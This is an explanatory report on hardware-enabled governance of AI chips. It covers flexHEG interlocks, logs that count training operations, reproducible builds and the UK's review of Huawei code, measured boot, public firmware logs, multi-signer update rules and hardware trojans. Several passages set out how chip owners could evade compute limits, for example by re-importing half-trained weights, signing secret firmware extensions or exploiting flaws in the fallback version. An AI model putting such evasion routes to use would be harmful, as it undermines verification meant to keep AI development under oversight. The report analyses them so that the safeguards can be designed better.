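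| Software | The operator runs a checking program on the server's main processor | It is the quickest method, and outsiders can write the program | It can produce evidence about use but cannot prevent forbidden use |

The software method relies on trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that can attest to which program they are running. In April 2025, the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were developing records of model training based on these environments. But an owner can run other work outside the protected area, and Petrie and Aarne doubt that the method would withstand a sophisticated attacker with unrestricted physical access.

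For integrated hardware, they estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to change all leading designs. Once a new generation appears, the previous one remains useful for advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, according to data from the research institute Epoch AI. The whole transition would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts serious work, so one that started in October 2026 would finish displacing the older chips between mid-2030 and late 2034. The estimate assumes that the stock of chips keeps growing at its recent pace, and slower growth would lengthen the transition.

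Petrie and Aarne think the best compromise is to put the interlock into the network card. Network cards carry the traffic between servers and have access to the accelerator's memory, and many can encrypt data at full speed. They can also be replaced, so a third party could supply an open flexHEG card without redesigning the GPU. Amazon puts its own cards into Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, and its Nitro system already uses network cards to keep customers' workloads apart.

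But the network cards carry only traffic between racks, not the data that the 72 GPUs in such a rack exchange over NVLink. The interlock would therefore have to treat the whole rack as one device, inside one enclosure, and rely on memory readings or other measurements to determine what happened inside. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might falsify memory readings on their way to the card. A separate network connects the rack to storage and the internet, so its cards would need the same treatment. Large cloud companies also have their own network hardware and protocols, which would be expensive to replace.

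### Counting operations on two chips

The interlock helps enforce rules such as a limit on training computation. An owner could split one large run across many chips and describe each part as a separate small job, so the guarantee processors must track which computations contributed to which results. Petrie and Aarne's design attaches a log to all data that moves between chips.

To start a chip, its owner first turns the power off long enough to clear the memory. The interlock then gives the chip a new session number with a count of zero. Whenever the chip sends data, its interlock includes its whole log. The receiving interlock adds any missing chips to its own log and keeps the higher number when both logs list the same chip.

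In the earlier example of double counting, chip 1 performs 2,000 operations, and chip 2 performs 1,000 more and sends the result back to chip 1, so the true total is 3,000.

| Event | With a single running tally | With a log for each source |
|---|---|---|
| Chip 1 performs 2,000 operations | Chip 1 has 2,000 | Chip 1's log: chip 1, 2,000 |
| Chip 2 receives the data and performs 1,000 | Chip 2 has 2,000 + 1,000 = 3,000 | Chip 2's log: chip 1, 2,000; chip 2, 1,000 |
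| Chip 1 receives the result | Chip 1 has 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 | Chip 1's log: chip 1, 2,000; chip 2, 1,000; total 3,000 |

The single tally counts chip 1's 2,000 twice, because the 3,000 that comes back already includes it and chip 1 cannot detect this from the number alone. With a log, chip 1 finds its own entry with the value unchanged and adds only chip 2's entry.

A single tally wouldn't always work if chip 1 kept the larger of the two tallies instead of adding them, either. It would get the right answer here, 3,000. But if chip 1 had first done 2,000 operations and chip 2 had independently done 1,000 before they combined their results, the larger tally would be 2,000, while the true total would still be 3,000. Keeping the higher number is safe only for entries about the same chip, because that chip's count never goes down, so the higher number includes the lower one.

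The log is small. Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session number and 12 for the count, so a million chips need about 28 megabytes, which adds little to the gigabytes that accelerators normally exchange. A full record of every operation would be much larger. Petrie and Aarne estimate ten kilobytes per second for each accelerator, or a gigabyte per second for 100,000 of them.

An owner could still try to evade the limit by training a model up to it, exporting the half-finished weights, and bringing them back as supposed training data for a new run with a count of zero. One defence is for an auditor to inspect samples of the incoming data and sign their hash. Another is to delay the use of outside data. With a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and a three-month delay, reaching 10<sup>27</sup> would take ten runs with nine delays between them, which adds 27 months of waiting on top of the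 training time. (Petrie and Aarne count ten restarts and arrive at 30 months.) The delay would slow evasion but not prevent it, and it would inconvenience honest developers with fresh data.

The protocol also assumes that each interlock has an accurate count of the operations its own accelerator has performed. Petrie and Aarne suggest using performance counters, the instructions sent to the chip or an estimate from power use. If a local count is wrong, the log's total will be wrong even if the protocol works correctly, so A's experts would need to examine the counting method as closely as the protocol.

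### The roadmap and its timing

Petrie and Aarne propose four projects, with a total budget of $10 million to $100 million, that a third party could start without an accelerator manufacturer.

| Project | Estimated work |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure for existing data centres | 2–10 person-years |
| Guarantee processor | 2–4 person-years to study existing network cards, 10–40 to design an open processor |
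| Accurate record of the operations that accelerators perform | About 20 person-years for the description language and checks, about 4 for translation tools |
| Automatic checks of the rules | 4 person-years for basic rules, at least 10 more for sophisticated ones |

The basic work would take 42 to 82 person-years in total. That is small for a chip industry project, but the $4.1 million recommended in 2024 is less than half of the lowest budget. Petrie and Aarne expect the third project to bring the biggest advance. In it, the server or accelerator would report each operation as it happened, and the guarantee processor would recompute a random sample. If that proved too difficult, they would fall back on software that estimates the type of work from usage patterns, though this would be easier to deceive.

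The roadmap starts with an enclosure that reveals tampering but doesn't disable the chip in response. A would therefore need inspectors in B's data centres to check the enclosures. This early flexHEG could verify that B was keeping the agreement but could not enforce it, because B could openly renounce the agreement and keep using the chips.

Petrie and colleagues say they are confident that some variant of flexHEG is technically feasible. This is a modest claim, since they now accept a device that only verifies and that needs inspections, and they expect early versions to compromise on security. Much of the remaining uncertainty is about integration. Cloud companies and chipmakers would have to cooperate before anyone could install a new card in a large data centre, and nobody has shown how easily the declaration of operations would fit into advanced training software. Petrie and colleagues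 also concede that sceptics may be right that the proposal is excessive for the problems AI will cause, or that it will arrive too late.

The timing is the most doubtful part. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, because companies planned enormous data centres for 2025 to 2030 and might still be using that hardware years later. They expected deployment to take two to four years even if integration went smoothly. Counted from April 2025, only the shortest estimate would have met the target, and the longest would have run to 2029. Integrated hardware could not have displaced older chips before the end of 2028, even if a manufacturer had begun on the day the report appeared. For an agreement in the next few years, A and B would most likely have to work with chips already in their data centres, using retrofitted cards, new firmware and seals.

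## From published source code to the firmware a chip runs

Suppose state A publishes the specification and source code for version 7 of its governance firmware. State B must verify that the source code does what the specification says and nothing more, that A's chipmaker compiled the signed binary from that source code, and that B's 10,000 chips are running that binary. Engineers have tried each of these checks on other equipment, with mixed results.

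### Reading the code and proving it correct

B's engineers could start by reading the code. The UK spent a decade doing this with equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* describes the arrangement. The centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned and funded it, but permanent staff needed the same security clearance as members of the UK's intelligence services. The signals intelligence agency GCHQ chose which products they examined, until its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took over that role. From 2014 a senior GCHQ official, and later the head of the NCSC, chaired an oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. The accountants Ernst & Young checked each year that the centre was operating independently of Huawei's headquarters.

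Finding suitable reviewers was hard. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2016 that 359 people had applied between April and December 2015. Nine accepted an offer, and one withdrew before starting. The centre then had 30 staff, and it had 38 by the end of 2018, according to the Board's *Annual Report 2019*. That year the staff completed 39 evaluations of individual products and three of products as an operator would install them, or about one evaluation per employee.

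That year they reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators. Many were both serious and basic, such as default passwords and memory errors in code that outsiders could reach. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual report 2020* (2020), Huawei's developers had also redefined some safe functions as unsafe ones, so a reviewer who relied on the names would have missed the danger. The number of reported issues rose again in 2019. The NCSC attributed the increase to better reviewing and some particularly poor components, rather than to a further decline in Huawei's quality.

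The NCSC did not believe the Chinese state had caused the defects. But an attacker can exploit an accidental flaw as easily as a planted one, and the reviewers were still finding flaws after years of work. B should expect human review to find many errors in version 7, but it shouldn't treat a clean review as proof that no errors remain.

Formal verification can provide that proof, within limits. Engineers write the specification in a logical language, translate the code into the same language, and prove that the specification allows everything the code can do. A secret shutdown function would add a behaviour that the specification doesn't allow, so nobody could complete the proof while the function was there. A computer program checks every step of the proof, and B could run that check itself without trusting A's mathematicians.

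The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. In 2009 a team at the Australian research centre NICTA completed a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code matched their specification. Testing and use had revealed 16 defects in the C code, and the proof work revealed another 144. Designing and writing the kernel had taken just over two person-years. The proof took about 20, of which nine went into general tools and methods. Excluding those nine, the team verified about 790 lines per person-year. At that rate, 50,000 lines of governance firmware would take about 63 person-years, and engineers would have to repeat part of the work for each update.

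The 2009 proof of the seL4 kernel assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly language were correct. Later proofs covered the binary for some processors and showed that the kernel stops programs from reading or changing each other's data without permission, but they did not rule out leaks through timing. Any such proof also depends on the quality of the specification. If A's specification says that the chip "may halt when it detects a fault" without defining a fault, firmware with a secret shutdown could satisfy it. B's experts would still have to read the specification closely, and seL4's specification is thousands of lines long.

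The US defence research agency DARPA applied these methods to vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). In one trial, professional hackers started with control of one part of the computer system on Boeing's unmanned Little Bird helicopter and failed to take over the rest in six weeks. The HACMS teams verified the kernel and certain critical components, while much of the other software ran unverified in isolation from them. Davidad therefore goes further than the evidence when he cites HACMS, which he dates to 2013–2017, as proof that engineers can write software "completely free of exploitable bugs".

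Davidad excludes supply-chain attacks and physical attacks on the hardware. He also says that adapting Nvidia's drivers to seL4 and verifying them would take a lot of work, though AI might do some of it. A more realistic goal for B is a proof of the short program on a guarantee processor.

### Rebuilding the binary

A proof about the source code won't help B if A's chipmaker compiled something else. B could compile the source code itself and compare the hashes, but two honest compilations of the same code often produce different files. For example, the compiler may record the date or the folder name, or process the source files in whatever order the disk lists them. Any such difference changes the hash, so B could not tell from the hash alone whether a mismatch came from a different date or a backdoor.

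A reproducible build removes these accidental differences. For version 7, it would work as follows:

1. A publishes the complete source code, along with the exact version and settings of the compiler and every other tool.
2. A's engineers replace the date and other variable inputs with fixed values and put the files in a fixed order.
3. A's chipmaker compiles the code on a clean system, with nothing left over from earlier builds.
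4. B repeats the process on its own computers. It cannot reproduce the signature without A's private key, so it removes the signature from A's file and compares the hash of the rest with its own.

If the hashes match, B knows that this source code and this compiler produce this binary, but B still has to trust the compiler. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that added a secret password whenever it compiled a computer's login program. When it compiled a new copy of itself, it inserted the code that did this, so the behavior would survive even if Thompson deleted every trace of it from the compiler's source code. If A and B both used such a compiler, their hashes would match and both copies of version 7 could contain the same backdoor.

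B can test for this with diverse double-compiling, a method developed by the computer scientist David A. Wheeler. B first uses an unrelated compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source code, which gives a new compiler, X. B then uses X to compile the same source code again, which gives Y. X will differ from the suspect binary, because the unrelated compiler translates code in its own way, but it should behave as the source code specifies. If the suspect compiler's makers used it to compile its own source code reproducibly, Y should match the suspect binary bit for bit. A match rules out Thompson's trick unless the unrelated compiler contains it too. Another solution is to prove that the binary itself is correct, as the seL4 team later did.

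### The attempt to match Huawei's binaries

HCSEC spent most of its first decade trying to match the binaries in British networks to the code it had reviewed. Its standard, which it called binary equivalence, was looser than a reproducible build because the files could differ as long as engineers could easily explain the differences.

The first attempt, in 2011, failed because the source code was incomplete. The HCSEC Oversight Board explained in 2020 that a team at Huawei's headquarters had been extracting only the code for features that British operators had bought. In December 2016 Huawei promised to supply all of the code and the environments needed to compile it. When it sent the code again during 2017, every new package contained more code than before, according to the board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018), so the reviewers had been reading only part of the software for years.

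The complete code revealed the deeper problem that Huawei could not repeat its own builds. Its engineers examined four products from different parts of the company and found the same failure in each. After much work on both sides, they could repeatedly build one of the four to match the version on sale.

The board already knew about the incomplete code and the unrepeatable builds when it wrote its report *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), but it still concluded that HCSEC met its obligation to provide assurance that the risks had been "sufficiently mitigated". In July 2018 it said that it could provide "only limited assurance". It hoped to have every product in order by mid-2020.

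By March 2019 no British operator had managed to install the one repeatable build, because it depended on particular versions of other software that their networks could not supply. HCSEC had not finished checking the other three products, but it had found out why the builds varied:

- Huawei's build systems contained source code and other files left over from previous builds.
- Some of its compilers did not always produce the same output from the same input, or changed their output according to settings on the computer.
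- Some components had the same version number but contained significantly different code.

HCSEC had described many of these faults in a 2016 report, and Huawei had rejected its findings. The NCSC now advised Huawei to redesign the whole build process instead of repairing it one product at a time. Huawei said it would spend $2 billion over five years to improve its software engineering, but the board described this as an initial budget for "as yet unspecified activities".

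HCSEC finally verified binary equivalence for eight product builds in 2019, which gave it confidence that it had inspected those products in the form that British networks were using. But in its 2020 report the board called each match a "bespoke project" rather than a normal result of Huawei's process, and the NCSC doubted that the company would keep producing such matches. HCSEC also had many versions to analyse, including five of Huawei's 5G base station that were in use across four operators.

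In 2020 Huawei again met the standard for eight builds. It promised to do so for every official release of its network products sold in the UK from that December. But the board found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software that year. The board had warned in 2019 that a link between source code and binary is no evidence that the code is well written or secure.

US sanctions then made the work harder, because Huawei began to replace American components and HCSEC had to examine more hardware. In July 2020 the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain products because it was concerned it could no longer provide enough assurance about them.

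The board had argued that modern software engineering normally makes binaries traceable to their source code as a side effect. John Gilmore, a veteran of the free software movement, objected in a mailing-list post, *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure* (2020). He thought it unfair to hold only Huawei to this standard, since developers of operating systems and firmware seldom met it. If he was right, that is a reasonable defence of Huawei, but A's chipmaker may well have the same problem, which would be bad for B.

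Huawei had a strong commercial reason to satisfy the UK, and it still took eight years from the first attempt to produce eight matching builds. B would therefore be wise to demand a reproducible build of version 7 before it accepts the chips. A guarantee processor's firmware should be much easier to reproduce than a telephone network's software if its engineers plan for this from the start.

### Measured boot and attestation

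B now trusts a binary but doesn't know whether the 10,000 chips are running it. A chip can attest to the hash of its firmware, but firmware starts in stages, and a genuine first stage might load a malicious second one. To cover every stage, measured boot records them all in a single number.

Suppose version 7 consists of a loader, a small operating system and the program that counts computation. Their hashes are h<sub>1</sub>, h<sub>2</sub> and h<sub>3</sub>. The root of trust contains a register that software cannot set directly. Software can only extend it, which means joining a new hash to the register's present value, hashing the two together and storing the result. If H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to", the process has five steps:

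1. The chip starts with r<sub>0</sub> = 0 in the register. The root of trust hashes the loader, stores r<sub>1</sub> = H(r<sub>0</sub> ‖ h<sub>1</sub>) and starts the loader.
2. The loader hashes the operating system, stores r<sub>2</sub> = H(r<sub>1</sub> ‖ h<sub>2</sub>) and starts it.
3. The operating system hashes the counting program, stores r<sub>3</sub> = H(r<sub>2</sub> ‖ h<sub>3</sub>) and starts it.
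4. B sends a fresh random number, and the root of trust returns it together with r<sub>3</sub>, signed with the chip's secret key.
5. B calculates r<sub>3</sub> from the binary it compiled itself and compares the two values.

A change to the counting program would show up in r<sub>3</sub>, because the operating system would record the program's hash there before starting it. The altered program could not practically find an input that restored the expected value. But r<sub>3</sub> only records what the chip loaded, so it would stay the same if an attacker later used a bug to change the running program in memory.

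B must also be sure that a real chip produced the signature. At the factory, the chipmaker signs a certificate for each chip's public key, and anyone who receives an attestation checks that certificate. A's chipmaker could therefore certify a key held on an ordinary computer, and that computer could then sign attestations as if it were a chip running version 7. If A had agreed to the same limit on its own training runs, it could use these fake chips to deceive B.

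Petrie and colleagues want all parties to be able to monitor the supply chain for guarantee processors until they trust the processors. To prevent false certificates, this monitoring would have to cover the moment when the factory creates and certifies the keys. The two states could also require each chip to have certificates from both, so that neither could certify a nonexistent chip alone. Neither measure would help if A had altered the circuits of the root of trust.

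A, by contrast, worries that B could defeat attestation on the chips, because B has them in its own buildings. Researchers have recently shown that people with physical access can do this on widely used commercial hardware. A would therefore have little reason to trust attestations from B's chips unless a strong secure enclosure protected their keys.

### Public logs of approved firmware

A chipmaker could sign two different firmware files and call both version 7. If it gave the ordinary file to most customers and the other to one data centre, both signatures would be valid. That data centre would notice only if it compared hashes with another customer or compiled the source code itself.

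A transparency log makes this much harder to hide. It is a public list whose operator can add entries but cannot secretly change or remove them. The chipmaker adds the hash of each new firmware file, and the chips refuse any file that comes without proof that its hash is in the log. Apple uses a similar system for its Private Cloud Compute AI servers. An iPhone sends data only to servers that attest that they are running software listed in Apple's public log.

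The proof is short because the log arranges its entries in a tree of hashes. With four entries a, b, c and d, the operator hashes them in pairs and then hashes the two results together:

root = H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d))

To prove that c is in the log, the operator supplies only d and H(a ‖ b). The chip can calculate the root from these and c, then check that it matches the published one. The proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles, so a log with 2<sup>20</sup> entries, about a million, needs 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes. B could carry them to a disconnected data centre along with the update.

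The operator could still try to keep two logs, showing one to B's chips and the other to everybody else. To prevent this, independent witnesses sign each new root after checking that it keeps all the earlier entries, and the chips require several of their signatures. If A, B and some neutral states each ran a witness, A could not create a private log for B's chips without help from the others. The log only guarantees that a harmful version would be public, so somebody would still have to read the code behind each entry, and the states would need rules for approving new versions.

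### Two open-source roots of trust

Secure boot, measured boot and attestation all depend on the root of trust. Chipmakers have traditionally kept its design secret, but the OpenTitan and Caliptra projects publish theirs.

OpenTitan is a design for a complete root-of-trust chip. Google develops it with partners that include lowRISC, a British non-profit company. They publish the logic design (a description of the digital circuits in a hardware language), the firmware, the tests and the documentation. B could therefore read how the chip checks a signature and extends its register.

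A manufactured OpenTitan chip also contains parts whose designs are not public:

- The cell library, which supplies the layouts of the small standard circuits that make up the digital logic. It belongs to the chip factory or its suppliers, who share it under confidentiality agreements.
- The analogue blocks, which include the clocks and the sensors that detect attacks on the supply voltage. OpenTitan publishes models of how they should behave, but not their circuits.
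- The memory blocks, including the permanent memory that holds secret keys.

B could not tell from the published files alone whether the voltage sensors worked or whether somebody had added a way to read the keys from memory.

The Taiwanese company Nuvoton began manufacturing the production chip in February 2025, according to Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025). In March 2026, Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) reported that Chromebook laptops containing the chip were on sale. TechRadar's *Chromebooks and data centers today, Pixel and more tomorrow* identifies the first models as the Dell Chromebook 11 CC11260 and its 2-in-1 version. Google had also started introducing the chip in its data centres, and lowRISC said in *OpenTitan Ships in Chromebooks* that it expected that deployment later in 2026. Designers can build another version, called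 Darjeeling, into a larger chip. The chip company Rivos announced in October 2025 that it had provisioned a root of trust based on Darjeeling, according to the timeline on OpenTitan's website.

The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC tested engineering samples and production chips, assuming a strong attacker. Its *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* reports that the tests led to several hardening measures. Its *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* adds that the tests included side-channel attacks, which try to infer secrets from physical signals such as power use. Working with the design teams at Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton probably helped the institute find weaknesses, but B would want its own experts to repeat the tests on chips they choose.

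Caliptra is a smaller block that chipmakers build into a processor, network card or AI accelerator. It measures the chip's firmware at startup and signs attestations. It reuses some OpenTitan components. The project publishes Caliptra's logic design and firmware, but the company that builds it into a chip supplies the memory, the cell library and the rest of the chip, and can keep all of these secret.

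Microsoft, Google and AMD announced Caliptra in 2022, and Nvidia joined later. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* predicted that Microsoft and Google would require Caliptra in every computing, networking and storage-controller chip that suppliers delivered to their data centres. The prediction came from conversations with engineers, so it is evidence of the companies' plans, not of products on sale.

If A's chipmaker built Caliptra into its accelerators, B could read the code that measures the accelerators' firmware and signs the result. But if the chipmaker kept the rest of the firmware closed, as Nvidia largely does, B would receive a trustworthy hash of firmware it could not read.

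## How rules can be updated without escaping the audit

The flexHEG design allows firmware updates and relies on several parties to approve each one. Updates make it possible to fix errors in the code that counts computation, and to revise the limit as developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer operations. But state B's audit of version 7 doesn't cover version 8, which may contain code that nobody has examined.

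### Counting signatures

Petrie and Aarne set out k-of-n approval as a short program. The guarantee processor stores a list of n authorised signers with their public keys, and the number k of signatures that an update needs. When it receives a new firmware file, it takes these steps:

1. It hashes the file.
2. It takes the first signature and looks for the signer on its list. If the signer isn't there, it skips the signature.
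3. It also skips the signature if it has already counted one from the same signer.
4. It checks the signature against the hash with that signer's public key. If the signature is valid, it adds the signer to the count.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with the other signatures. It accepts the file as soon as the count reaches k, and rejects it if the signatures run out first.

Step 3 stops state A from submitting its own signature three times, but the program cannot detect whether A secretly holds two other signers' keys. Aarne and Petrie expect the manufacturer to load the public keys during assembly, so every signer would want to check those keys on a sample of chips. The program also does not check version numbers, so the chip needs rollback protection.

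### What a signature has to mean

A signer who approves version 8 without opening it counts as much as one who has studied it for a month. For a signature to be evidence of an audit, each signer would have to do at least four things:

- compile the source code and confirm that the result matches the proposed file, which requires a reproducible build
- compare the source code with version 7 and find the reason for every changed line
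- check the changes against the agreement and specification, and repeat any tests or proofs that they affect
- sign the hash that it calculated itself, not one that A's chipmaker sent.

Suppose an update needs approval from three of five states, A to E. A's chipmaker proposes version 8 and describes it as a repair to the chip's clock. All five states compile the source code and get the right hash, which confirms that the proposed file was built from that code. D's engineers then find 14 changed lines, 11 of which concern the clock. The other three make the chip stop if a licence contains a certain number in a field that is normally empty. A's chipmaker cannot explain these three lines, and D refuses to sign.

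The chips may install version 8 anyway. If A, C and E have signed, the count reaches three, and the program has no way to record D's objection. Blocking an update takes n − k + 1 refusals, which here means three. (Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, which is one too few. A state with two of the five votes could not block an update that the other three supported.)

How much protection the rule gives depends on whether signers share what they find. Assume that A planted the three lines, and that each of the other four states has an independent 30% chance of missing them. A signs its own update and needs two more signatures. If states that find the lines refuse without telling anyone, the chance that at least two others miss them and sign is:

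1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup> − (4 × 0.3 × 0.7<sup>3</sup>) ≈ 35%

That is slightly worse than relying on one independent reviewer, who would miss the lines 30% of the time. A higher threshold helps but also makes a necessary update easier to block.

| Rule | Chance that A's hidden change passes | Refusals needed to block an update |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 35% | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 8% | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.8% | 1 |

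The five states could get most of the benefit of unanimity, without giving each one a veto, by requiring all of them to publish their findings before anyone signs. D's discovery would then warn C and E. Even under the 3-of-5 rule, A's change would pass unnoticed only if all four reviewers missed it, a probability of 0.8%. The 30% miss rate is only illustrative, and the real improvement would be smaller because reviewers who use the same tools tend to miss the same things. C and E could still sign after reading D's report, but they would be accepting the three lines knowingly.

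### Voluntary and compulsory updates

If updates are voluntary, B can keep version 7 until its own experts have audited version 8, so its chips never run code that B hasn't audited.

The drawback for A is that B may stay on a version with a known hole or an outdated limit. Aarne and Petrie consider letting states retaliate against any owner whose attestations show an old version. If the chips allow rollback, B could attest to version 8 and then quietly return to version 7. If they don't, B could delay the update until its rivals had installed it, leaving B the only state still able to break the new rule.

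A compulsory update removes that choice. In the licence scheme that Petrie and Aarne describe, the guarantee processor stops the accelerator if its licence has expired or its firmware is older than the licence allows.

For example, B's chips might hold licences that expire on 31 March 2027 and require at least version 7. The signers approve version 8 on 10 January. B can keep using version 7 until 31 March, but the next licence requires version 8. The licence cannot put unapproved code on the chips, because version 8 still needs its three signatures, but it gives B's auditors only 80 days to check version 8. If they haven't finished by then, B must either run code it has not fully checked or switch off its chips.

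Shorter licences bring new rules into force sooner, but they leave less time for the audit. They also mean more work for operators, although licences can reach disconnected chips by any channel. The chip also needs a reliable way to measure time. Petrie and Aarne mention counting processor cycles instead of using a real-time clock, but an owner could then leave some chips idle and use their remaining allowance later under the old rules. They suggest requiring usage reports to prevent this, which would give auditors one more thing to verify.

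Aarne and Petrie describe another arrangement, in which each firmware version has its own expiry date. If the signers could not agree on a successor, every chip would stop, so Aarne and Petrie would let some of the signers extend the current version. This creates a way around the audit. A state could publicly approve version 8, secretly sign an extension for version 7, and keep using it in some of its data centres. The chips there could not detect that version 8 existed. Attestation would reveal the old version, but not on chips that the state claimed to have lost in transit.

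To prevent secret extensions, Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each signer's private key inside a guarantee processor that puts a serial number on everything it signs. They leave the details to further research. A public log could also stop a state from keeping an extension secret, if chips accepted extensions only with proof that they were in the same log as the firmware.

### Numbers, code and the approval rule

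Some updates need much less review than others. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a large majority of signers might have to approve a change to the whole system, while a smaller majority could change a parameter file within a fixed range. With five signers, new code might need four signatures, while three could move the training limit anywhere between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup> operations. When they approved the code, the signers would audit the whole range by checking that the chip does what was agreed at every permitted value. They could then change the limit within a day, without another audit. Davidad's idea of updating policies every ten minutes could probably work only this way.

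The allowed range for each setting is hard to choose. If a range started at zero, three signers could halt all training by changing one number, without changing any code. Ten settings with ten possible values each also give 10 billion combinations, too many to test individually on the chips, so the signers would need a proof that covered them all. A parameter file could also hold the weights of an AI model that classifies workloads. Changing those weights could change the chip's decisions as much as new code would, so the signers should review them as code.

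Updates can also change the approval rule, by replacing signers or altering k, the number of signatures required. The parties need this option in case a state leaves the agreement or someone steals a key, but it is also the easiest way to escape the audit. Version 8 would need three signatures to lower k from three to one, but A could then install version 9 alone. States that approve version 8 would in effect be approving everything A signs afterwards.

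The parties could require all five signatures for any change to the approval rule, but the code that enforces this requirement would have to be in a bottom layer of firmware that nobody can change. Otherwise, four signers could remove that code through an ordinary update.

Petrie and colleagues doubt that early flexHEGs could use such a layer to forbid backdoors, partly because its designers would have to get it right the first time. A layer that protected only the list of keys and the thresholds would be much simpler, and engineers might be able to prove it correct. But if one signer lost its key or refused to cooperate, the other four could never replace that signer.

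### A baseline that nobody can revoke

If updates are compulsory, B still depends on whatever the signers approve in future. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (August 2024) therefore suggested a permanently approved version of the firmware that any chip could return to, to stop forced updates from imposing ever more intrusive rules. The later reports call these permanent rules a baseline ruleset, and Petrie and colleagues compare it to a "bill of rights" for computation.

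They describe two kinds of permission that the baseline could contain. It might always allow a chip to run any workload in a cluster too small to be dangerous, as long as the cluster's connection to the outside was too slow for the cluster to be used as part of a larger one. It could also permit particular workloads that the authorities had signed as safe, such as running a given AI model with given safeguards.

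The baseline is the most rewarding code for an auditor to examine, because no later update would make that work obsolete. B could spend years on it or pay for a formal proof. If B's licences expired while its experts were still reading version 8, the chips could fall back to the baseline instead of stopping. B could then continue its small or pre-approved workloads, but not its largest training runs.

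The same permanence makes any mistake very serious. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that nobody can patch a security flaw in the fallback version without the users' cooperation. Suppose the baseline allows clusters of up to 64 chips, but an error in its code undercounts the data that leaves a cluster. An owner could let its licences expire, return all 10,000 chips to the baseline and link 157 small clusters into a large one. A could publish a correction, but an owner who wanted to cheat would have no reason to install it. An irrevocable approval of an AI model has a similar problem, because people may discover how dangerous the model is only after its release.

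The baseline's level is also hard to set. A generous baseline would let owners ignore much of the agreement, while a very restrictive one would protect them little more than having no baseline. Aarne and Petrie consider a baseline technically very challenging for early versions and suggest it could be added later. That seems sensible, since a few years of use would reveal errors while the signers could still force owners to install corrections.

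### The urgent patch

Suppose someone discovers a serious flaw in version 7, the signers need 30 days to review the repair, and licences last 90 days. An owner who renewed its licences just before the signers approved version 8 could keep using version 7 for almost 120 days after the discovery. Cutting licences to 30 days would reduce this to about 60 days. One-week licences would reduce it to about 37 days, but operators would have to load new licences 52 times a year instead of about four.

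The urgency of a repair depends on whom the flaw harms. If the flaw lets an outsider read B's data, B will want to install the repair at once, so a voluntary update is enough. If it lets B reset the count of its training operations, B has a reason to keep version 7 for as long as its licences allow. Publishing the repair then makes matters worse for A, because B's engineers can compare the two versions to find the error A's chipmaker corrected and exploit it until the licences expire.

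Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first firmware versions should expire after about a month, so that the signers can quickly force owners to install repairs. This doesn't shorten the review, but AI might. Petrie and colleagues imagine some AI systems writing new verification software while others check it, with at least as much computing power spent on checking as on writing. Each signer would need to run its own checks with an AI system it trusted, because a hidden flaw in a shared system could mislead all five.

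Software developers often keep a flaw secret until users have had time to install the repair. The signers could do the same by reviewing the source code privately and publishing it after the old licences expire. They could put the file's hash in the public log immediately, so that outsiders could later compile the published code and check the result against the hash. Until then, states outside the group would have to trust the signers. The larger problem is that the signers are themselves bound by the limit, so a private review would tell B about the flaw before its chips had to install the repair.

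B could also prolong the delay. Aarne and Petrie worry about a state that discovers a flaw, uses it to escape the rules, and then withholds its signature from any repair. One such state could block the repair under a 5-of-5 rule, but it would need two others to refuse as well under a 3-of-5 rule. Requiring all five signatures is therefore the best way to catch a hidden change, but also the easiest rule to abuse in an emergency.

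Accepting only two signatures in an emergency would speed up updates but badly weaken the audit. In the earlier example, A would need only one other state to miss its planted lines. If the signers did not share their findings, the chance of that would be 1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or about 76%, even if reviewers were as careful as usual, and in an emergency they would probably be hurried. Making the emergency version expire quickly would limit the damage, but the chips could not safely return to version 7 afterward, so they would have to stop or fall back to the baseline.

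A safer option is to prepare restrictions in advance. Version 7 could include a setting that turned off one function, such as joining a large cluster, and the signers would audit that setting with the rest of the code. If they later found a flaw in the function, they could approve turning it off within hours and review the full repair at normal speed. The announcement would reveal which function was faulty, but not how to exploit it. Owners would lose the function until it was repaired, and the setting would not help with a flaw in the signature check or the clock. An owner who wanted to keep the flaw could also ignore the new setting until their licence ran out, so A would still need short licences.

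## What inspecting a manufactured chip can and cannot show

The audit of an update ends with a file and its hash. State B relies on each chip to report that hash truthfully, but a chip with altered circuits might not. A hardware trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a chip's design or manufacture that adds or weakens a function. The US Department of Defense first discussed such changes publicly in 2005, according to *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues. The paper's examples of what a trojan might do include a kill switch and an information leak, which are also B's main fears about A's chips.

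### How a design becomes a chip

Secure boot offers a small example of what a trojan could change. A chip should accept a firmware file only if the signature is valid and the version number is high enough. (Real chips check this in more complicated ways, often more than once.) The rule takes six forms on its way into a finished chip, and somebody could change it at each one:

1. The logic description, in which engineers write the rule in a hardware language: accept = signature valid AND version high enough. OpenTitan and Caliptra publish this part, so an outside reader could notice an extra condition.
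2. The netlist, a list of standard cells (small ready-made circuits, such as AND gates) and the connections between them. A program produces it from the logic description, and a corrupted program could choose a different cell.
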